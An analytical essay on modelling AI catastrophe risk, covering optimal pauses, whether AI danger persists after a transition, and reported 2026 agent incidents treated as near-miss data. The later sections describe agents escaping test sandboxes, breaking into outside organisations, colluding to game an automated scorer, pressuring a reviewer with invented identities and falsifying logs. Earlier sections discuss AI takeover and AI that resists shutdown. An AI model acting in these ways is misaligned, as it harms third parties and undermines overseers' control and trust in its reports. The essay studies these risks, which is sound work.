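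When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Very fast safety progress favors an early launch because the risk is soon gone, and so does very slow progress because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because they place less value on the centuries of extra life a launch might bring. This effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

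His more detailed model divides the wait into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers work with weaker systems, and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Once they have AGI but haven't deployed it, they can probe it and use it to help with safety research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

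He also adds safety tests during the pause. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from one with a 10 percent chance, since they pass 80 and 90 percent of the time, but a system that is almost certain to be dangerous can soon be identified by its repeated failures. With tests like these, launching early after good results and late after bad ones is better than fixing the launch date in advance.

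Bostrom's pause thus comes at the end of development, when pausing adds the most risk in Gan's model. They disagree about how dangerous a powerful system is before it is deployed. Bostrom assumes that the danger from AI itself comes with the launch, so people who wait are exposed mainly to ordinary mortality, which he doubles to 5 percent a year in one pessimistic variant. Gan assumes that a system is already dangerous once it exists and is in operation, and the final system carries a state hazard of about 60 percent a month at full speed. Waiting one month at that rate would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's late pause makes sense only if developers can study a finished system while keeping it under control.

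## Whether AI danger ends when the transition does

In the simplest arrival model, a world that makes a safe transition faces no further danger from AI. This assumption holds only if the hazard rate falls close to zero after the transition and stays there. If the rate settles at a higher level, AI is more like nuclear weapons, whose invention was a single event that created a lasting danger.

### Why the hazard might fall

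One reason to expect the danger to fall is that well-behaved AI could help keep its successors well behaved. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes this as the AI industry's main strategy so far. Each generation of automated researchers would train a slightly more capable one. OpenAI had a safety team that planned to do this, but has since dismantled it.

Advanced AI might also control dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that it could put civilization under a single authority able to manage existential risks. Wei Dai argues along related lines, in a comment on Harris (2023), *Summary: High risk, low reward*, that once a civilization's technology is close to the best that is feasible, it could build defenses against every known threat without worrying that a new invention would get around them.

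For AI to be a one-time danger, only AI risk has to fall. Many people make the broader claim that all existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

### Four more centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that hypothesis in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts with a constant 20 percent risk of extinction per century, or about 0.22 percent a year. The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, the chance of surviving two is 0.8², and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

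0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

At 0.1 percent per century, the same sum gives 999. Moderate reductions in risk raise the number much less. A commenter on Harris's post, titotal, points out that an AI that permanently halved the risk to 10 percent would raise the expected number only from four to nine.

Thorstad then lets the risk stay at 20 percent for some number of centuries before it drops permanently. He measures the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, in present-day centuries of human life. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent, the value is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries. The three factors are the reduction in risk, the chance of surviving the second perilous century and the expected length of the safe period.

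| Length of the perilous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% per century | Value if it is 0.1% | Value if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So the risk has to fall a long way, and soon. Even a drop from 20 percent to 1 percent per century would leave an expected future of only 99 centuries after the perilous period. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes a later Thorstad paper that considers survival for another billion years. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long would require a constant risk below about two in a million per century.

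### What AI would have to do

Thorstad looks for something that could produce such a drop and is unconvinced by the candidates he considers. Humanity might become wiser, for example by acting as one. But some countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting humanity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge as it is to those countries' leaders now. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

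The idea he takes most seriously is that richer societies buy more safety, which Aschenbrenner modeled in 2020. He objects that technology, rather than consumption, drives the worst risks, and that real societies underspend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model partly meets the first objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still assumes a sensible planner.

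Thorstad mentions the argument from AI only in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. Larks, a commenter, objects that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. The complaint is fair, and titotal, who had defended the omission, came to agree that the argument deserved more than a footnote. Thorstad's calculations still show that AI would have to reduce risk roughly 200-fold within a few centuries for the argument to work.

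Wei Dai thinks the danger from AI will probably end when the transition does. A permanent risk of 10 percent per century would require a threat with no defense, or with a defense so expensive that nobody would pay for it, and he puts the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer, replies to another commenter that the danger from AI itself would return every century as long as humans were much less capable than the machines they were trying to control.

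Wei Dai's argument works better for pathogens than for AI. A system powerful enough to stop every other threat would be dangerous if it failed or if the wrong people took it over, so somebody would have to show that this risk was also tiny.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, objects to assuming a constant rate. The Stern Review on climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that figure was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent seem equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the lower rate.

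The same effect makes the expected number of centuries a poor summary of the danger. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century forever, the expected number of further centuries is 4, and the chance of lasting ten is 11 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century after two centuries raises the expected number to about 640, but raises the chance of lasting ten centuries only to 16 percent. Thorstad and his critics mostly disagree about how much to value that small chance of a very long future, a question that someone forecasting the next few centuries doesn't need to answer.

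### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether there has to be a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over the world, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

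Her example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without that earlier damage might have recovered from the same attack.

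Kasirzadeh draws decisive AI risk as a sudden jump and accumulative risk as a zigzag that climbs over time, with partial recoveries. She doesn't convert either into a hazard rate, but we can sketch one for each. Decisive risk suggests a hazard that spikes around the arrival of very capable AI. For accumulative risk, the hazard is the rate of triggering events multiplied by the chance that society is too fragile to survive one.

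Suppose a serious shock comes once a decade on average, and the chance that it causes an unrecoverable collapse rises steadily from zero to 10 percent over fifty years. The hazard of collapse then rises from zero to 1 percent a year. The chance of collapse is about 1 percent in the first decade, 9 percent in the last decade if society has survived until then, and 22 percent over the whole period. If society then stays equally fragile, the hazard remains at 1 percent a year, and no transition ends the danger.

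A decisive catastrophe can be a recurring risk, however. Nuclear war would be abrupt, but it could happen in any year. If a safe superintelligence did nothing to stop a rival from building a dangerous one, the risk could spike again with each attempt. "Decisive" describes how a catastrophe unfolds, so the claim that the hazard falls to zero after the transition needs its own argument.

The accumulative hypothesis has a different weakness. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. A modeler could accept her rising curve for global disasters and still use a much lower one for permanent collapse.

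### Danger after a successful handover

Growiec and Prettner, both economists, model dangers that persist even if the transition goes well at first. They call it an AI takeover when AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer intervene, which could happen because people hand over control voluntarily. The AI may be misaligned from the start, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing. It may also start with good goals but be non-corrigible, meaning that nothing can correct those goals when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

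p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned and p₄ the chance that it is non-corrigible. If each is one half, the total is about 19 percent. Immediate misalignment contributes 12.5 percentage points, and the other 6.25 come from AI that seemed safe at the handover.

A delayed catastrophe could come with no warning in the survival record. In one scenario, the AI's idea of human welfare leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. Nothing goes wrong until a new technology lets the AI stop providing it. The survival curve stays at 100 percent until that date and then drops to zero. In another scenario, the AI stops working, and people who depend on it for everything can't run the machines it built.

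The hazard might also grow with the economy, through pollution, weapons or the loss of human purpose. If the AI's values were fixed before anyone understood these side effects, it might do nothing to reduce them. Growiec and Prettner try one hazard rate that rises with the logarithm of consumption and another that levels off at an upper bound:

m(t) = ε log C(t) and m(t) = m̄ (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1))).

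C is consumption, measured so that bare subsistence is 1. The constants ε and ζ set how strongly the hazard responds to consumption, and m̄ is the upper bound. When consumption grows exponentially, the logarithmic hazard increases by the same amount every year.

The table compares these with a one-time risk, assuming that consumption starts at subsistence and grows by 30 percent a year. It uses 0.00001 for ε, 0.1 percent a year for m̄ and their value of 0.00005 for ζ.

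| Hazard after the takeover | Extinction within 100 years | Within 500 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time risk of 10% at the takeover | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Levels off at 0.1% a year | 7% | 37% | 62% |
| Rises with the logarithm of consumption | 1.5% | 31% | 78% |

The rising hazard looks safest for the first century but is the most dangerous after a thousand years. Both continuing hazards eventually make extinction certain. But growth of 30 percent a year would multiply consumption about ten-trillion-fold in a century, and it can't go on for long. If the hazard depends on consumption, it should stop rising when growth stops, so the bounded version is more plausible over long periods.

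Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much danger a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth. In one central example, the limit is a 0.28 percent one-time chance of immediate extinction, or a continuing hazard that levels off at about 0.009 percent a year. At that yearly rate, the continuing hazard takes about 32 years to add up to the one-time risk. These limits depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If extra wealth loses value somewhat more slowly, the acceptable one-time risk rises to 45 percent.

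Nobody has measured any of these hazards, and Thorstad's doubt about tying existential risk to consumption applies here too. The more useful result is that AI can be treated as a one-time risk only if its goals are good at the handover and remain correctable through every later change in the world and in the AI itself.

### Ten releases at 2 percent each

Developers release AI models in generations, so the transition may be a series of steps. If each of ten generations has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. At two generations a year, this resembles a recurring hazard of about 4 percent a year. Unlike a recurring hazard, the risk from new generations ends when the releases stop, although the models already in use may still be dangerous.

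The total is lower if the generations share a source of uncertainty. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the standard safety method is fatally flawed, and that otherwise it works for every model. Ten releases then carry a total risk of 2 percent. Similarly, a thousand identical bomb tests carry about the same risk of igniting the atmosphere as a single test.

The total risk also depends on whether each release makes the next one safer. If the risk starts at 2 percent and halves with every release, the total stays below about 4 percent however many releases follow. If it stays at 2 percent per release, the total reaches 87 percent after a hundred releases. A series of releases is therefore a one-time danger if the risk per release shrinks quickly enough or the releases end, and a recurring danger otherwise.

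A record of safe releases is only weak evidence about which of these is happening. Past releases would give a good base rate if they were exchangeable with the next one, but each new model is usually more capable than the last. A constant risk of 2 percent per release and a risk that starts at 0.02 percent and doubles each time give nearly the same chance of catastrophe over ten releases, 18 and 19 percent. The chance that the first nine are safe is 83 percent with the constant risk and 90 percent with the doubling one, so nine safe releases are slight evidence for the doubling risk. If the risk is doubling, the tenth release has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 2 percent.

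A model with bad goals can be harmless if it is too weak to do much damage. Growiec and Prettner cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try" because a misaligned system that is able to take control won't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. On this view, earlier releases never tested how an AI behaves when it could get away with a takeover, which is what matters most.

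That probably goes too far if it means developers learn nothing from earlier releases. They can find out which safety methods break as models improve, and they can look for bad goals in models too weak to act on them. But they have to argue that those lessons carry over to more capable models. Physicists faced a similar problem when they built bigger bombs, but they could check an energy balance, and AI developers have no known equivalent.

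Time spent running the same model is a better source of comparable trials. Six months without an incident are some evidence about the seventh if the model, its users and its powers stay the same, but much weaker evidence about a successor model.

### Observations that would favor each picture

Serious failures short of catastrophe could help show whether the danger from AI is recurring or ends with the transition, if analysts record when each failure happened, which model caused it and how widely people were using that model.

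| Picture | Observations that would favor it |
|---|---|
| One transition, then safety | Each generation reliably finds flaws that testers have planted in its successor. Serious failures become rarer even as models gain capability and freedom to act. |
| A series of steps | New kinds of failure cluster after each release and become rare once developers fix them. |
| A continuing hazard | Failures keep occurring at a similar rate per hour of use, long after a model's release. |
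| A rising, accumulative hazard | Essential services lose the ability to run without AI. Recovery from ordinary outages and attacks takes longer each time. |

A long pause in releases would be especially informative if companies kept running their existing models. If new kinds of failure stopped appearing, most of the danger probably came from the steps to new models. If failures continued at the same rate, more of it came from operating the models. The result would still be hard to interpret, because during the pause developers would be repairing the models and criminals would be learning how to exploit them.

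These observations all concern small failures, and a catastrophe could have different causes. An AI waiting for an opportunity to take over might cause fewer visible failures than an honest but clumsy one, so a falling failure rate could appear in both the safest case and the most dangerous one. Tests with planted flaws would help only if the AI couldn't tell them from real work.

Even after a successful transition, people couldn't conclude from survival alone that the danger had ended. By the calculation used for the years without nuclear war, they would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly as long as Homo sapiens has existed, to establish with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 0.1 percent per century. They would need some other reason to think they were safe, such as a well-tested theory of how their AI systems work.

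## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as near-miss data

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems, and in one case real people, during cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent here is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools. Nobody intended the agents to attack those targets, and no large-scale harm followed. Such incidents might therefore give modelers of AI risk near misses that are frequent enough to count, as false alarms and crises do for nuclear war.

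The 2026 incidents are near misses only in a loose sense. Some were computer security accidents, because the agents got into the systems. In relation to humans losing control of AI, the incidents are better described as precursors, meaning early events in a sequence that went no further.

### What the agents did

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and the models had weaker safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environments, broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face's servers, and took a limited amount of private data. An internal research model carried out most of this activity.

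OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR and the safety group Redwood Research study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get credit for tasks they couldn't solve.

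After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test machines connected.

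AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
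|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or agents involved | About 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Out of | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs | 122 runs |
| Safeguards | Reduced | No standard deployment safeguards | Developers' cyber filters off |
| Internet access | Not intended | Not intended | Intended |
| How the tester found out | Security alert | Search of old records | Security alert |

Even the number of incidents depends on what is counted. There were three disclosures, but counting each of Anthropic's three break-ins separately gives five incidents, and counting every run or agent gives about 716. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers all three of Anthropic's break-ins. Someone who counts database entries would therefore give the three together the same weight as a single faulty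 chatbot.

### What 8.2 percent is a percentage of

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2 percent) included unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, the usual 95 percent interval for that rate would be about 4 to 15 percent. The true uncertainty is wider because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, and AISI says the 19 actions it catalogued came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent.

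The average also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 affected runs.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

At these rates, 122 runs of Mythos 5 would have produced about 26 affected runs, while 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced three or four. So the 8.2 percent partly reflects how often AISI used each model.

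It also reflects the tasks. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. The same models might have caused far less trouble on a test with fewer impossible tasks.

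Anthropic's rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's. The two rates are compatible because they measure different things. AISI gave its agents internet access and counted attempts, most of which failed. Anthropic counted successful break-ins across runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

To get a rate for deployed systems, a modeler would have to split their use into sessions that resemble the tests and sessions that don't:

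P(attack) = P(attack | test-like) × P(test-like) + P(attack | other) × P(other).

Suppose there are a billion sessions a year, and one in a million resembles AISI's tests, with open internet access, no filters and a very hard hacking task. At the tests' rate of 8.2 percent, those thousand sessions would include about 82 attacks of this kind. If the other sessions produced an attack only once in ten million, they would add about 100 more. The tests don't measure this second rate, which covers nearly all use. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

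### How the nuclear regulator scores a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses minor events at American reactors to estimate the risk of major accidents. A review committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyze such precursors, and the accident at Three Mile Island the next year made the recommendation more urgent. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the resulting program, which assigns these events a probability of damage to the reactor core.

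After an event that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage. If equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that time. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least about one in a million, as important at one in 10,000 and as significant at one in 1,000.

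A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a reactor loses outside power. It has two backup generators, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, and if both fail, the operators have a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If one generator was already out for repairs, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to one in 1,000. Both events end harmlessly, with the lights back on, but the second was a hundred times as dangerous. The method treats what actually failed as certain and gives everything else its usual chance of failing.

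In 1996, a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba plant in South Carolina while one of its backup generators was unavailable. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage from this event at one in 500. The most recent significant precursor on its list, from 2002, involved damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, among other faults, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It puts the chance of core damage in that case at about one in 170.

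According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), nuclear plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024, screening removed 141 of them, and the year ended with ten precursors. There were 74 precursors in the decade from 2015, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Counting all 74 equally would hide this difference, and an unweighted count of AI incidents could mislead just as badly.

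### What the method would need for AI

The NRC calculates its numbers from a model of each plant that lists the ways a core can be damaged and the chance that each safeguard fails. Engineers can check many of those chances, for example by starting the backup generators every month.

Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Before an agent's break-in to a company's servers could lead to humans permanently losing control, the agent would also need a reason to keep its access, enough computing power to keep running, ways to survive shutdown attempts, and a way to do irreversible damage. Nobody has measured the chance of any of these. Anthropic saw no evidence in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own, so the models may not have attempted the later steps.

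Developers can measure how well some safeguards work. OpenAI (2026) claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This is useful evidence, but the agents acted without those guardrails and might have behaved differently with them.

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is also riskier for AI than for reactors, because an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, independently, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if an agent that gets past one has a 50% chance of using what it learned to get past the other, both fail once in 200 times. Reactor safeguards can also fail together, for example in an earthquake, so reactor analysts have to consider shared causes too.

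The method also needs fairly stable equipment. In its 2024 report, the NRC found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of accident sequences, so a generator failure from 2015 is still informative. AI models change within months, which makes it hard to treat successive releases as repeated trials of the same system. Anthropic's incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack. Mythos 5 inferred that it might be on the real internet but then concluded that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic says that this fits a pattern of improvement but cautions against concluding much from three cases.

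AI companies could meet the reporting condition before the others. American reactor operators have to report certain kinds of events by law, and inspectors provide a second source. One of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding, with no event report. Even so, the NRC admits there are gaps, since operators usually don't have to report the failure of one backup system when another is available.

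The AI record has much larger gaps. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it didn't find them until it searched in late July. The two organizations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this scope excluded the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Wijk and colleagues also warn that their data missed a small fraction of the activity and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

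The investigators also found that agents had deliberately falsified the log in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. The cases they found were all small trials and easy to spot, but a safety record is much harder to use if the systems it covers can alter it.

METR has called for fuller investigations. The Decoder reports that these would establish which models and safeguards were involved, what in training caused the behavior, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Of these findings, the last would be closest to what catastrophe modelers need.

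### The probability that the incidents leave out

The formula for nuclear precursors multiplies the rate of each kind of event by the chance that it leads to war. For AI, incident reports could eventually supply the rates, but we would still lack the probability that an incident leads to catastrophe. That probability matters most for future systems more capable than those in the reports.

Suppose five such incidents happen each year. If each has a one in a million chance of leading to catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.0005 percent. If the chance is one in 100, the annual risk is about 5 percent. Ten times as many incidents would raise either figure at most tenfold, far less than the 10,000-fold gap between them.

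The harmless outcomes do little to narrow that gap. With the flat prior that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear false alarms, five harmless incidents would imply a one in seven chance that a break-in by a 2026 model would end in global catastrophe. Hardly anyone would believe that, and the number comes almost entirely from the prior. It would take about 3,000 harmless incidents, all with comparable models, to show from outcomes alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was below one in 1,000.

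Even 3,000 harmless incidents might not help us estimate the risk from a more capable agent. An agent can fail to cause a catastrophe because safeguards stop it or because it isn't capable of causing one. The number of incidents doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first offers any reassurance about a more capable agent.

### What a rising count could mean

Statisticians usually analyze incident counts with a Poisson model, in which the expected count is the amount of exposure multiplied by a rate. For AI incidents, reporting has to be included as well:

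expected number of reports = N × r × d,

where N is the number of agent runs, r is the chance of an incident per run, and d is the chance that someone notices an incident and reports it. The table starts with five reports in a year and shows three made-up ways to reach fifty.

| | Agent runs | Incidents per run | Share reported | Reports | Actual incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5 | 100 |
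| More agents | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| More dangerous agents | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 50 | 1,000 |

The reports are identical in the last three rows. In one of those rows, the world is no more dangerous than before, and probably safer, because developers now find out about half of their failures. More agents raise the total danger but not the danger of each run, and this difference matters when choosing between limiting use and changing the models.

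Anthropic's search shows how strongly detection can affect a record. The public record contained none of its break-ins in early July and three by the end of the month, the earliest of them from April. Charting them by date of disclosure rather than date of occurrence would show a sudden jump, even though the problem had existed since spring.

To fit the model properly, analysts would need companies to publish N, which they could do without revealing much about how their systems work. Two teams could estimate d by searching the same records separately. If one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the total is probably about 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It would underestimate the total if agents hid their actions well, because both teams would tend to miss the same incidents.

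A Poisson model also assumes that incidents occur independently. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack recruited one another, so they are closer to one incident than to 700 for estimating how often such attacks start. Counting them as 700 incidents would make the estimated rate appear accurate to within about 4 percent.

### Resilience or vulnerability

People can interpret the same near miss as evidence that a system is safe or that it almost failed. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about past near misses can wrongly lower people's perception of a hurricane's risk and make them less likely to protect themselves.

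In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin then studied when this happens. They gave people hypothetical decisions about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise with a hurricane approaching and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. People who saw the earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. When the description emphasized how close the event had come to causing harm, people were more likely to take precautions. The effect appeared in several settings, though people may choose differently when money or lives are at stake.

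The AI incidents support both readings. In AISI's most serious case, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic expresses cautious optimism. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it might be the last warning shot we get.

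Which reading is right depends partly on what people expected beforehand. Suppose two safeguards stand between an agent and a serious accident. An analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 percent or 20 percent, so the estimate for each is 10.5 percent. Then the first safeguard fails and the second holds. The estimated failure rate of the first rises to 19 percent, because the failure is strong evidence that it is a poor safeguard. The estimate for the second falls only to 9.5 percent, because even a poor safeguard usually works. The estimated chance that both fail rises from 1.1 to 1.8 percent.

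So a near miss should usually alarm people who trusted the safeguard that failed. If the analyst had already known that the first safeguard failed half the time, they would have learned nothing from its failure, and the second safeguard's success would have lowered their overall estimate by about a tenth.

AISI's experience resembles what the experiments found. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It had come to treat uneventful tests with weak agents as evidence about strong ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. That looks more like poor communication than complacency, since OpenAI says that one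 team saw some of the activity in late May but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about it.

### Which estimates should change

A single case shows that a kind of failure is possible, even without a count of total runs or a model of what comes next. At both OpenAI and AISI, agents in separate runs helped one another without permission. Agents also tried to deceive real people and attacked organizations unrelated to their tasks. A risk model that omitted these behaviors or gave them a negligible probability needs to change.

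The incidents also provide a little data on particular safeguards, such as whether an organization would notice a break-in by an AI agent. Hugging Face noticed, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not. Starting from a flat prior, two failures in three cases raise the estimated chance that the next victim won't notice from 50 to 60 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 25 to 90 percent. Claude got into its targets with basic techniques, so these organizations may have had worse security than most. The estimate is crude, but it is based on an observed frequency for one branch of a fault tree, which Barrett and Baum did not have in 2016.

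How much the incidents should change the larger arguments is a matter of judgment. Carlsmith gave 40 percent to his third premise, that AI systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't avoid it but are still attractive to deploy. Someone struck by the fact that Anthropic's models attacked strangers despite their safety training might raise that to 50 percent, which would raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if advanced AI arrives, from 7.9 to 9.9 percent. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and someone who agrees would revise the premise less. Either way, the incidents provide hardly any evidence about his fifth premise, that such failures would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power.
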